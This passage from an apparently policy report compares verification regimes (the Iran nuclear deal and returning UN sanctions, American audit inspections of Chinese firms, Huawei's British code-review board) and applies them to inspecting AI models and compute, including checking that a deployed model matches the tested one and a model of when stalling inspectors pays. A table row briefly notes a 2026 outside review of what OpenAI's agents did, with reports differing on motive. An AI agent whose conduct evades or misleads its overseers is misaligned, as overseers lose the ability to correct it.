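Britain maintains that the sanctions bind every UN member whether or not anyone monitors them, but in practice each government decides for itself whether they are in force. A team outside the UN, including France, Germany, Britain and the United States, could replace UN monitoring, according to The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions*. Several governments set up such a team for North Korea after Russia ended UN monitoring of the sanctions there in 2024. A team for Iran would avoid the veto,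 but Iran's allies could easily dismiss its reports as partisan.

### Inspectors in Iran up to November 2026

Iran and the IAEA agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo on 9 September 2025, during the 30 days. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that by 19 November it had inspected many of the facilities that the bombing had not damaged (IAEA 2025). Iran did not let inspectors into the bombed sites, and it cooperated even less after a new war began on 28 February 2026. The agency said on 13 November that inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station that September but no other facility (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*).

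The missing information matters because the uranium Iran held before the bombing would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further, by an IAEA yardstick cited in The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The agency believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site but does not know how much survived in total. On 18 November, Grossi said the agency could not confirm that Iran's nuclear activities were peaceful.

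Iran now openly ties inspections to other matters. Three days before Grossi spoke, Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, said that inspectors would not enter the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met, according to the Arabic-language newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA had earlier called safe access to these sites "materially impossible" because of the attacks. An American diplomat replied that IAEA inspectors had worked throughout the war in Ukraine. Bombing is a legitimate reason to keep inspectors out of a ruined building for a time, and Iran may also fear that their reports will help someone choose the next targets, but neither danger prevents Iran from reporting to the agency where its uranium is.

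The IAEA's Board has gone back to the ordinary route of reporting Iran to the Security Council. It found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025 but put off the report three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council*. In September 2026 it voted 23 to three to refer Iran. The Europeans had already used the one procedure that could get round a Russian veto, so the Council can respond only by passing a new resolution, which Russia or China can veto. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

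### Whether 24 days was too long

Israeli and American opponents of the deal objected that 24 days gave Iran time to clean up a suspected site. Iran could have had even longer, because the IAEA had to explain its concerns before it asked for access, and Iran had no deadline for replying.

The deal's defenders answered that uranium is hard to remove completely, and later events support this. IAEA inspectors found uranium traces at undeclared Iranian sites, and Iran's failure to explain them led to the Board's finding in June 2025. But the agency had been investigating since 2018, and the traces alone could not show everything Iran had done at the sites, because tests of explosives or electronics need not involve uranium. The deal also banned computer models of nuclear explosions, which Iran could have deleted in minutes, and a company could delete the records of an AI training run just as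 quickly.

The 24-day limit was only one of several safeguards. Under the deal, inspectors would monitor Iran's uranium ore for 25 years and important centrifuge parts for 20. To run a secret enrichment plant, Iran would have had to obtain both without the inspectors noticing, then empty the plant in about three weeks while foreign satellites monitored the road. The IAEA's ordinary rules set no deadline for resolving access disputes, so critics who wanted faster inspections were comparing the deal with terms Iran had not accepted in any agreement.

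The 24-day limit was probably short enough for inspectors to catch an enrichment plant but too long for them to catch a small laboratory. Shortening it would have done little about the initial exchange, which had no deadline, or about an Iranian refusal at the end.

### An all-or-nothing penalty

A second criticism is that the return of sanctions was too severe to be useful. The Council could not respond to a small breach by restoring only one of the six resolutions. Iran had also warned in the text of the deal that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying. An accuser therefore had to decide whether a breach was serious enough to risk ending the whole agreement. For years the Europeans decided that it was not, even as Iran's enrichment went far beyond the limit, and they acted only when their power to restore sanctions was about to expire.

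Defenders can reply that Iran broadly kept to the nuclear limits until after the United States left the deal, so the threat of UN sanctions may have worked without being carried out. But Iran also had reason to comply because it was receiving the sanctions relief it had bargained for. Once American sanctions had returned and foreign companies had pulled out, Iran had much less to lose from UN sanctions. The deal also allowed a smaller response, in which a dissatisfied participant suspended just some of its own commitments, but the Europeans had few benefits left to withdraw because American sanctions had already driven away most of the trade.

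It is harder to show that the sanctions drove Iran to stop cooperating with inspectors. Iran had already suspended cooperation in June 2025, before the Europeans complained, and inspectors were back at many sites in November, after the sanctions had returned. The bombing and the renewed war explain the loss of access at least as well. The sanctions did not bring Iran back to the deal either. The American ambassador Dorothy Shea told the Council that their return "does not preclude later removal through diplomacy", according to Daily Sabah's *UN Security Council keeps Iran sanctions, leaves room for delay*. But removing them would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto, so any of the three could demand more even if Iran readmitted the inspectors.

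## American audit inspectors and Chinese companies

The United States had more success with an automatic penalty in a dispute with China over company audits. For years China kept American inspectors from seeing the files of Chinese accounting firms. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would eventually force the firms' clients off American stock exchanges if this continued, and in 2022 China let the inspectors in. Chinese officials took part in the inspections, but the inspectors answered only to the US government, so this was not a joint technical body.

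### Audit files and state secrets

A listed company pays an accounting firm to check its accounts. The firm keeps working papers that record what it did, such as which invoices it traced to a delivery and which balances it confirmed with a bank. Investors never see these papers. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other American companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the auditors. Its inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, read the papers and interview the staff to judge whether the firm had enough evidence to approve the accounts. The PCAOB answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets.

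Any firm that audits a company listed in the United States must accept these inspections, wherever the firm is based. More than 50 jurisdictions complied and only mainland China and Hong Kong did not, according to the SEC's *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations*. France, Germany and Japan agreed to joint inspections, in which their own regulators' staff work alongside the Americans (*China Must Reform How It Supervises Auditors*, an opinion article in Caixin Global, 2019).

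China objected that foreign inspections would infringe its sovereignty and that audit papers might contain state secrets. In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) issued rules limiting what American regulators could do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). The worry about secrets was reasonable, since an oil company's audit papers might include survey data and a telecoms company's might show which ministries it serves. But Chinese officials decided what counted as secret, and refusing inspections also protected any company that was faking its sales. Washington said poor auditing had contributed to a series of frauds at Chinese companies listed in New York, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Greek news site Euro2day.

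### Agreements without inspections

The SEC and the CSRC signed their first memorandum on cooperation in 1994. The Journal of Accountancy reported that an American delegation went to Beijing in July 2011 to begin what then PCAOB chairman James Doty called "accelerated efforts" to settle the dispute. The following year the PCAOB announced a deal that would let its staff make observational visits to China. It still could not carry out inspections there, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Announces Agreement With China On Production Of Audit Work Papers*.

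In May 2013 the two sides signed a memorandum on exchanging audit papers for investigations of suspected wrongdoing. It did not allow cross-border inspections, according to FM magazine's *Pact enables US, Chinese regulators to co-operate on enforcement* (2013). The CSRC could also refuse a request if it decided the papers contained "sensitive information", according to Mondaq's *Implementation of the MOU entered into between US PCAOB and Chinese regulators*. Doty said he would assume in good faith that the memorandum would "open up some access", while the CSRC called it "a significant step", Carrier Management (2013) reported. The PCAOB (2013) later added a note to its announcement of the memorandum, saying that Chinese cooperation since then "has not been sufficient".

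The Hong Kong firm PKF even used the 2013 memorandum as a new argument for refusing. When the PCAOB demanded testimony about its audits of a Chinese company, PKF replied that the Americans had to go through the Chinese authorities. The PCAOB took action against the firm for failing to cooperate, according to a January 2016 release reproduced by Webb-site.

The PCAOB could already revoke a firm's registration, which would force the firm's clients to find another auditor or risk losing their American listing. It did this to several Hong Kong firms in 2016 and 2017, but never to the Chinese affiliates of the four big international accounting networks. Revoking their registrations would have left many large companies without an auditor at once and hurt the companies' American shareholders, so the PCAOB had good reason to hold another round of talks instead. Meanwhile, the companies' shares kept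 trading and China lost nothing by refusing inspections.

### The 2020 Act

Congress largely took this choice away from the regulators. In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that it had invented roughly $300 million of sales. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law that December, required the PCAOB to determine whether a foreign government's position prevented it from inspecting audit firms "completely". If so, the SEC had to identify the companies that used those firms and ban trading in the shares of any company identified for three consecutive years.

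The ban required neither proof that a company's accounts were false nor China's consent. Similarly, the return of UN sanctions on Iran did not require a Russian vote.

In December 2021 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB 2021) determined that it could not fully inspect accounting firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. The decision affected 15 firms and 191 client companies worth about $1.9 trillion. China had insisted on reviewing audit papers before the American inspectors saw them, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Issues Report on China Hong Kong Determinations* (2021). The law firm Davis Polk calculated that two more years of such determinations would have led to a trading ban in 2024. Alibaba, JD.com and Baidu were among the companies at risk.

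Congress shortened the period from three years to two in late December 2022. China had already admitted the inspectors by then, so the change itself cannot explain China's decision. However, the Senate had voted for the shorter period in June 2021, and Beijing may have expected it to become law. The original Act counted only obstruction by authorities in the accounting firm's own jurisdiction, as a regulatory notice on Justia (2021) shows. The amendment extended this to authorities in any foreign jurisdiction, according to *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*. This matters for Hong Kong, which the Act treats as a separate jurisdiction, because an order from Beijing could block an inspection there.

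### Two accounts of the August 2022 agreement

On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with the CSRC and China's finance ministry. According to the SEC's *Statement of Protocol*, it consisted of a general statement and two protocols, one on inspections and one on investigations. The regulators did not publish the text, so outsiders had to rely on each side's description.

According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the agreement, the Americans alone would choose the firms, audits and suspected violations to examine, "without consultation with, nor input from, Chinese authorities". They could see audit papers with nothing removed, keep what they needed, and directly interview anyone who had worked on the audits.

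In its account of the agreement, the CSRC gave Chinese officials a larger role than the SEC did. It said the two sides would coordinate their plans in advance and the Americans would obtain papers through the Chinese regulators. Davis Polk, comparing the two accounts, notes that the SEC described direct questioning of auditors, whereas the CSRC said Chinese officials would "take part in and assist" the interviews. The CSRC also presented the agreement as reciprocal, with each side entitled to inspect accounting firms in the other's territory.

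Both accounts can be true. Officials can agree on the dates of a visit without choosing which audits the visitors inspect, and an American can question an auditor directly while a Chinese official sits in the room. But an auditor may speak less freely in front of an official from his own government. The Congressional Research Service also pointed to special procedures that let inspectors view some information but not take it away.

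The vague wording probably made it easier for both governments to sign. Vagueness was less dangerous here than in the Soviet-American commissions because the PCAOB would decide for itself whether it had complete access. The Congressional Research Service warned that delay could leave the inspectors little time before their decision, due by the end of 2022. China had gained from delay in earlier talks, but now the PCAOB could respond by finding again that China was obstructing inspections, which would bring the trading ban a year closer.

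### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

The PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong from September to November 2022. The team was more than double the usual size and stayed nine weeks, about three weeks longer than usual (PCAOB, 2022). It inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen from mainland China and PwC in Hong Kong. The inspectors could not yet work on the mainland, so they read KPMG Huazhen's papers in Hong Kong.

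The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) describes how the team tested each promise. The team deliberately chose kinds of audit that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries. It started with five audits and later added three. In two of these, the firms had done part of the work for another auditor. The team added the third because of something a firm disclosed on the first day of fieldwork. The late additions made the test harder to prepare for, because neither the firms nor the officials could have known at the start which files the team would request.

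The team also asked for two batches of documents to take away, and the Chinese authorities met both deadlines. On 22 August, four days before the agreement, the PCAOB had given the CSRC a list of witnesses for its separate investigations. The PCAOB finished taking their testimony on 11 November, as planned.

On 15 December the PCAOB withdrew its finding of obstruction, which reset the count towards a trading ban. Its chair, Erica Williams, said this was no "clean bill of health" for the Chinese firms. The decision concerned only whether inspectors could do their work. She added that if China obstructed them again, the PCAOB could reconsider immediately, without waiting for the next annual decision.

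Chinese authorities still handled the audit papers before the inspectors saw them. Inspectors can easily spot a blacked-out line but may miss a removed document, although audit papers often refer to one another, which can reveal a gap. So the PCAOB had good evidence of access but could not be certain that it had seen everything.

### Deficiencies and fines

In May 2023 the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits, Nicodemus wrote in Compliance Week. These were all four audits at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four at PwC. Such a deficiency means the auditor approved the accounts without enough evidence, though the accounts may still be correct.

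The results suggest that nobody had tidied the files to impress the Americans. They are weaker evidence on whether secrets were removed, since an official removing a sensitive contract would have no reason to repair a bad audit. They also don't show that Chinese auditors were unusually careless. The PCAOB said in December that the problems it had found so far were similar in type and number to those in other countries' first inspections.

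Inspectors returned to Hong Kong in 2023 for a larger round covering about a dozen companies, according to unnamed sources in Accounting Today's *PCAOB renews inspections in China as tensions mount*. Later that year the PCAOB announced three enforcement orders against firms in China, with fines totalling $7.9 million. Two PwC firms whose staff had shared answers to internal training tests paid most of the fines. *Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB's Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms* describes the third order as the first against a mainland firm for deficient audits. In March 2024 the PCAOB also penalised three partners at KPMG's Chinese firm.

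By 2026 American officials again doubted China's compliance. In February Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, told a Senate committee that oversight of Chinese auditors would be "one of the main issues" for the PCAOB's new leaders, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026). Roland (2026) reported in *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* that they would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement. These suspicions did not prove obstruction, and the inspections continued. In October the new PCAOB chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched his staff at work in Shanghai and met the head of the CSRC in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). The Chinese news outlet Caixin (2026) reported that this was the first visit to mainland China by a head of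 the PCAOB since the agreement, and the Americans repeated that they would not lower their standards there.

### Why China gave way

Williams said that the access was "only possible because of the leverage" that the Act had created. She had an interest in praising Congress, but the order of events supports her. China had refused inspections for more than a decade before the law. In March 2022, three months after the first finding under the Act, the PCAOB opened three investigations of firms in China and Hong Kong. In April the CSRC began helping it get documents and proposed dropping a rule that had required Chinese regulators to lead on-site inspections. The agreement followed in August.

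China's need for foreign capital helps explain why the threat of a ban worked. Its economy was slowing in 2022, and its technology companies had lost much of their market value. Alibaba, JD.com and Baidu also had listings in Hong Kong, but these would have made up for only part of what they stood to lose. The need for capital cannot by itself explain why China changed its position, because Chinese companies had raised money in New York throughout the years of refusal. With only one case, it is also unclear whether the same law would have worked if China's economy had been booming.

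China may also have found it easier to grant access because some sensitive companies were leaving American stock exchanges. Didi, a ride-hailing company with detailed data on Chinese passengers, left the New York Stock Exchange in June 2022. On 12 August, two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave too. Once they left, China would not have to open their future audits to inspection.

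This probably made the agreement easier to accept, but inspectors could still see some sensitive material, because they examine past audits and their first sample included large state-owned companies. Accounting Today's sources said that Didi was in the 2023 round, a year after it had left the exchange. The Act may also have contributed to the departures, since companies facing a choice between inspection and removal could decide to leave early. In that case, the threat of removal gave inspectors access to some files but kept others out of future inspections. A government that had to declare its AI data centres could similarly move its most secret work out of the ones open to inspectors.

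The penalty was also easier to lift than the UN sanctions on Iran. China only had to admit the inspectors, and the PCAOB then removed the threat by a vote. The United States made no demands on trade or Taiwan, so China could expect that giving way on audits would be enough.

American regulators could impose the ban alone because they controlled the exchanges. China had no comparable threat, since American companies do not depend on Shanghai for capital, and its reciprocal right to inspect American auditors gave it little to bargain with. In a dispute between equal rivals, each might be able to answer a penalty with its own, or neither might control anything the other badly needed. The United States could bar a Chinese AI model from its market if the developer refused inspection, but a developer with no American customers would lose nothing. Huawei, by contrast, wanted to sell equipment in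 Britain when it opened its source code to reviewers there.

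## Huawei's code and the British oversight board

Huawei became prominent in Britain in 2004, when it won work on a major upgrade of BT's network. It later sold equipment to most of the country's other large telecoms operators. To manage the risks of relying on a Chinese supplier, the British government agreed with Huawei in 2010 that security specialists would examine the company's products and source code. This arrangement is the closest precedent for checking complex software from a supplier that the inspecting government distrusts.

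### The evaluation centre in Banbury

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned it, paid all its costs and employed its staff, but the staff needed the same security clearance as members of the British intelligence services. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, sponsored their applications. The centre's managing director in early 2015 had spent 40 years at GCHQ. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* (2015) says the centre's "primary obligation" was to meet GCHQ's requirements.

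Huawei paid the centre's staff, who numbered 38 by the end of 2018. They tested single products and whole networks as British operators had set them up. They normally sent their results to the government, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, Huawei might have to wait for the full details until the British had dealt with the risk, as happened in 2019.

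In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee asked for an urgent review of the centre and a larger role for GCHQ. The government's National Security Adviser carried out the review and found that the centre was independent enough and that Huawei's cooperation "appeared exemplary", but he recommended a board to oversee the centre.

### The Oversight Board

The board began work in early 2014. Ciaran Martin, GCHQ's head of cyber security, chaired it, and his deputy was Ryan Ding, an executive director of Huawei. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* lists eleven members: five British officials, three Huawei executives, the centre's managing director, and one member each from BT and Vodafone.

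The board worked by consensus, but if members disagreed, GCHQ could make the final decision as chair, so Huawei could argue against a finding but not block it. Every member had to agree in writing to any change in the terms of reference, which protected Huawei. The board reported each year to the National Security Adviser, who decided who else would see the report. Huawei could ask the board to respect commercial secrets, but it had less control over publication than AI companies have sought over their embedded evaluators.

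Auditors from Ernst & Young checked every year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre. The British government paid the auditors, who had security clearance, but Ding and Martin both had to approve the choice of firm. The auditors examined the centre's budget, hiring, purchasing, planning and reporting, but not the quality of its technical work.

The auditors raised no major concerns, but the smaller problems they found show how Huawei could have stalled the centre. Huawei was late with five of 30 hardware requests in 2019 and six of nine in 2020. In December 2020 the letter that gave the centre's managing director authority over money and staff expired before Huawei had issued a new one. A contractual matter that year also limited the government's freedom to choose which products the centre tested, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight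 Board Annual Report 2021*. The oversight board concluded that the late deliveries had not harmed the centre's work, but it insisted that no contract or negotiation should restrict the choice of products.

### Binary equivalence

Programmers write source code that people can read, and a compiler turns it into a binary, the instructions that a machine runs. The analysts in Banbury read source code, but British networks ran binaries that Huawei had built in China. Unless those binaries matched the source code, the analysts might have been reviewing a program that the networks weren't running.

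Binary equivalence means proving that the reviewed source code produces the program running in the network. The centre compiles the source code with Huawei's tools and settings and compares the result with the binary that Huawei released. The two can differ in harmless ways, such as a date stamp, but the engineers must be able to explain any differences because others, such as an extra block of instructions, might not be harmless. Even a perfect match shows only that the analysts read the right code, which may still be insecure.

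The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed. Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only the source code for the features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it during 2017. For years, therefore, the analysts had worked from incomplete code while the board assured the government that the risks were under control. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) repeats that assurance, although the board already knew about the missing code.

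Huawei could not reliably build the same binary twice, even with all the code. Its build computers contained leftovers from earlier builds. Some of its compilers could produce different results from the same source code, and components with the same version number sometimes differed. The centre had described many of these faults in 2016, but Huawei rejected its findings at the time.

Huawei and the centre chose four products for a trial. By mid-2018 they could repeatably build one of them, a piece of broadband equipment, but British operators could not use that version because it did not fit the rest of their networks. The centre had verified eight builds by the end of 2019. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that dealt with Huawei, complained that each was still a special project for Britain. It wanted Huawei's build process to produce equivalence automatically.

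A similar problem arises in showing that a deployed AI model is the one inspectors tested. Comparing file fingerprints works only if the company serves the exact file they tested, but companies often convert a model before serving it, for example by storing its numbers less precisely so that it costs less to run. The converted file has a different fingerprint. To show that it came from the tested model, the inspectors would have to repeat the conversion and get the same result, much as HCSEC did with Huawei's compilers.

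Comparing the models' answers would be easier but less conclusive, because the same model can give slightly different answers on different chips. Neither kind of match would show how the company trained the model. Proving that would mean repeating the training, which is far more expensive than compiling a program.

Updates add to the centre's work. In 2019 it had to analyse five versions of Huawei's 5G base station for four operators, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020). Inspectors would have the same difficulty with an AI company that changes its model every few weeks.

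### Limited assurance

In July 2018 the board lowered its rating and told the government that it could give "only limited assurance" about the risks. One reason was the lack of binary equivalence. Another was that many Huawei products used an old operating system from an outside supplier. Regular support for that system was due to end in 2020, but Huawei planned to keep some of the products in service for longer.

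The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* was harsher than the previous report. In it, the NCSC described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering and security. The centre had reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British operators in 2018. It had also compared two versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base station, the later of which was supposed to include the company's improvements.

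Both versions used OpenSSL, a free encryption library that many programs rely on. The earlier one contained 70 complete copies, from four different releases, and 304 partial copies. When a flaw is discovered in OpenSSL, engineers have to find and repair every affected copy. The later software was a real improvement, with only six complete copies and 17 partial ones, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

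The centre also counted unsafe functions for copying data within a computer's memory. These functions do not check whether the data will fit in the space set aside for it, so an attacker who sends too much may overwrite adjacent memory and perhaps take control of the machine. Under Huawei's own rules, programmers were supposed to use safe versions. In a part of the base station that handled outside traffic, analysts found more than 600 direct uses of unsafe functions from one family, about 11 per cent of all direct uses of that family. For functions that copy text, the unsafe share was about 22 per cent.

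Some of the code gave an unsafe function the name of a safe one, so a reviewer would think the programmer had followed the rules. The board wrote that developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it". According to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), no national government had published such a detailed statement of concern about Huawei's security before.

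### Slow repairs

In September 2018 the board asked Huawei for a plan to repair the 4G base station. Huawei had until 19 October and then got another week. The document it submitted mostly described its existing procedures. The board gave it four more weeks, but at the end of that time the NCSC and the operators saw no substantive progress.

Huawei then accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its software engineering. The board considered this a budget for activities that Huawei had yet to specify, and noted that the company had made similar promises since 2012 without visible improvement.

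The old operating system took years to replace. Repairs in the networks began eighteen months after the NCSC discovered the problem. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17 per cent of the affected circuit boards. They did the same for another 35 per cent in 2020, when a further 23 per cent reached the end of their supported life. A quarter remained, and the oversight board considered this good progress during a pandemic.

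Huawei was better at fixing individual faults than at changing how it wrote software. In 2019, while repairing serious flaws in its broadband equipment, it added a command that switched off some of the product's other defences. In 2020 it repaired every vulnerability the centre reported, but in 2021 the board said that the overall quality of Huawei's software had still not improved.

The delays probably reflected the cost and difficulty of rebuilding a huge amount of old code more than deliberate stalling. Huawei had little to gain from stalling, since bad software was damaging its reputation with customers it wanted to keep, and it asked for nothing in return for repairs. The board could do little to speed up the work because it had no power over which equipment the operators bought. In an emergency the NCSC could tell Huawei how to repair particular products, and it did so once in 2019,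 but it did not consider this a lasting solution.

### Why Huawei's members agreed to the findings

Huawei's members agreed to all this. The board adopted each of its reports from 2018 to 2021 unanimously, and none had a confidential annex.

The most obvious reason is that they could not have stopped the board. A Soviet commissioner in the Standing Consultative Commission could block any agreed statement by objecting, but GCHQ could have overruled Ding. Dissent would have done little except draw attention to the findings. The government had also published a report each year, so people would have noticed if one were missing.

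The narrowness of the question also helped, because Huawei's engineers could check the answer themselves. In June 2018 the board met at Huawei's offices in Shanghai, where the company explained how it managed components from outside suppliers. The NCSC chose OpenSSL as an example, and the engineers present searched Huawei's live development database for it. They found that Huawei allowed its products to use far too many versions of OpenSSL, including unsupported ones with known flaws. Huawei could hardly dispute a result from its own database. Its executives would probably have found it much harder to sign a report on whether Huawei worked for Chinese intelligence.

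The chair's power explains why Huawei could not block the reports, but not why it kept paying for the centre and sending executives to the meetings. Huawei wanted to sell equipment in Britain, where customers could choose another supplier, especially for the new 5G networks. The threat of losing customers was weaker for equipment already in use, since replacing it would cost the operators a great deal. Chinese companies' need for American investors had a similar effect in the dispute over audits. With one company and one board, it is impossible to say how much the chair's power and the threat of lost sales each mattered.

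### Backdoors and credibility

The board had no mandate to decide whether the Chinese state was interfering with Huawei's products. The 2019 report addressed the subject in one sentence, in which the NCSC said it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects the centre found. News coverage gave this more prominence, as in Caixin Global's *Huawei Risks Come from Poor Design, Not State Interference, U.K. Watchdog Finds* (2019).

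Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, went further, saying the report attested that the company's equipment "has no backdoors", meaning hidden ways into a system (Huawei, 2019). The centre's work could not support that claim, because a spy could disguise a backdoor as an ordinary programming mistake, and the centre had found hundreds of such mistakes. It also could not yet confirm that the code it was reading was the code the networks ran.

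The oversight may have lent Huawei credibility it did not deserve. Guo quoted Martin's remark that the British regime was "arguably the toughest and most rigorous" in the world for Huawei, and presented the company's openness to inspection as a reason to trust it. A foreign customer who knew only that Britain inspected Huawei might have assumed that the equipment had passed. This criticism is stronger because the reports up to 2017 were favourable although the centre had not had all the code. But the later reports also gave Huawei's opponents evidence, and Skadden noted that the 2019 report added technical detail to American officials' concerns.

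### The British ban of 2020

The findings did not lead directly to a ban. In January 2020, after the board had given limited assurance two years in a row, the British government still allowed operators to use Huawei equipment under restrictions, including continued testing by the centre.

That May the United States tightened its export rules, restricting Huawei's access to chips made abroad with American technology. On 14 July the British government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by 2027. The NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain products because it feared that, under the American rules, it and the centre could not give enough assurance about those products. Huawei would have to redesign its products with unfamiliar parts, and the centre had already found that such products would take more work to analyse.

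The board had no input into the decision, but its findings may have influenced the NCSC, which had little reason to expect a company with such poor control of its software to manage a hurried redesign well. American officials had also been warning about Huawei for some time, so the reasons for the decision may not have been only technical.

The American sanctions also affected the inspectors. The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, so it was on the American trade blacklist from 2019 and had trouble getting some testing tools. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved it into a separate company, still owned by Huawei, so that it could keep working. A joint AI inspectorate that relied on a blacklisted Chinese institute could have the same trouble getting chips and software for its tests.

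## What the cases show about preventing deadlock

Huawei could argue with its British overseers but could not block their reports, whereas Russia could hold up a grain ship just by withholding its approval. The table compares these two arrangements with eleven others.

| Case | Question | Staff | Decision rule | If no decision | Third party | What happened under disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
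| Geneva experts, 1958–59 | Which underground nuclear tests can instruments identify? | Scientists from both blocs | Consensus | No agreed figures | None | Agreement in 1958, separate annexes in 1959 |
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | How large were two explosions? | Technicians from both countries | Each side measured for itself | Treaty stays unratified | None | Matching results; treaty in force in 1990 |
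| Standing Consultative Commission | Does an ambiguous activity break a missile treaty? | Officials from both governments | Consensus | Activity continues | None | Small disputes settled, Krasnoyarsk radar not |
| Special Verification Commission | Does the 9M729 missile break the INF Treaty? | Officials from the member governments | Consensus | Missile stays in service | None | No measurement; treaty ended in 2019 |
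| Bilateral Consultative Commission | How should New START inspections resume? | Officials from both governments | Consensus | Bases stay closed | None | Russia called off the 2022 session |
| Brazilian-Argentine agency (ABACC) | Is any nuclear material missing? | Inspectors from the other country | Neither country can outvote the other | IAEA's Board may report the state | IAEA, with its own inspectors | Brazil and the IAEA compromised over Resende |
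| Korean nuclear commission | How should each side inspect the other? | Officials from both governments | Consensus | Sites stay closed | IAEA, working separately | No inspections |
| Istanbul grain centre | Does a ship carry unauthorised cargo or people? | Russia, Ukraine, Turkey and the UN | All four must agree | Ship waits | Turkey and the UN, as mediators | Russia delayed ships, then left |
| West Bank water committee | Which water projects may go ahead? | Israelis and Palestinians in equal numbers | Consensus | Project waits | None | Dispute over settlements stopped its work, 2010–17 |
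| Iran nuclear deal | Is Iran keeping to its limits? | Diplomats from eight participants | Five votes for access, consensus for most else | UN sanctions return | IAEA | Sanctions returned in 2025; Russia and China reject them |
| American audit inspections | Can inspectors see complete Chinese audit files? | American inspectors, with Chinese officials taking part | American regulator decides alone | Trading ban after repeated refusals | None | China admitted inspectors in 2022 |
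| Huawei oversight board | How secure is Huawei's software? | British officials, Huawei executives and operators | Consensus, then GCHQ decides | GCHQ's view prevails | Outside auditors | Huawei's members agreed to critical reports |
| Hugging Face review, 2026 | What did OpenAI's agents do? | Outside researchers using OpenAI's records | Each side reports separately | Outsiders go without access | None | Two reports that differ on motive |

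The default outcome explains these results better than the staffing or the difficulty of the question. The grain inspectors had one of the simplest questions in the table, and the Soviet and American commissioners were well qualified, but both bodies deadlocked when inaction suited one member. China, Huawei and Brazil stood to lose business by holding out, and all three cooperated to some extent.

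There are exceptions. The Joint Verification Experiment succeeded without the threat of a penalty because both governments wanted the result. The harshest default, applied to Iran, brought back the sanctions but did not get inspectors into the bombed sites.

### When stalling pays

A party gains from stalling when

D + p × V > C

Here D is the value of the delay itself to that party, p is the chance that the other side will offer a concession to end the delay, V is the value of that concession, and C is the loss the delay causes.

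In the earlier example of the imaginary states A and B, A is withholding the job records of its computing cluster. Their commission works by consensus, and A expects to hold out for six months. Each month without inspectors is worth 1 unit to A, so D is 6. A sees a 20 per cent chance that B will release a shipment of chips worth 10 units, so p × V is 2. A loses half a unit a month by annoying B, or 3 in all. A therefore gains 8 units by stalling and loses 3.

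Most of A's gain comes from the delay itself. Even if the two governments never discussed chips, A would gain 6 and lose 3 by stalling, so a ban on linkage would not change its decision. The ban would change it if the six months were worth only 2 to A. Without a ban, A would then stall in the hope of getting the chips, because it would stand to gain 4 and lose 3. With a ban, it would gain only 2 and so would not stall.

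Now suppose that A must switch the cluster off if it has not handed over the records after thirty days, and that A would lose 10 from the shutdown. The delay is now worth only 1. B can wait for the deadline, so the chance of a concession falls to 5 per cent, which adds 0.5. By stalling, A would gain 1.5 and lose 10.5, so it hands over the records.

The penalty can deter stalling without being certain. If A believes it will have to switch the cluster off with probability q, it loses 0.5 + 10q by stalling and comes out ahead only if q is below 10 per cent. A real government might well think the probability is that low, as Iran could after years of European hesitation. A law that takes the decision away from hesitant regulators, like the American audit law, raises the probability.

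A deadline works less well if A has something to hide. Suppose the records would reveal a forbidden training run, and A would lose 20 if the run were exposed. A would lose only 10.5 by missing the deadline, so it lets the deadline pass. B never sees the records, but A has to stop the training.

### Research on linkage and delay

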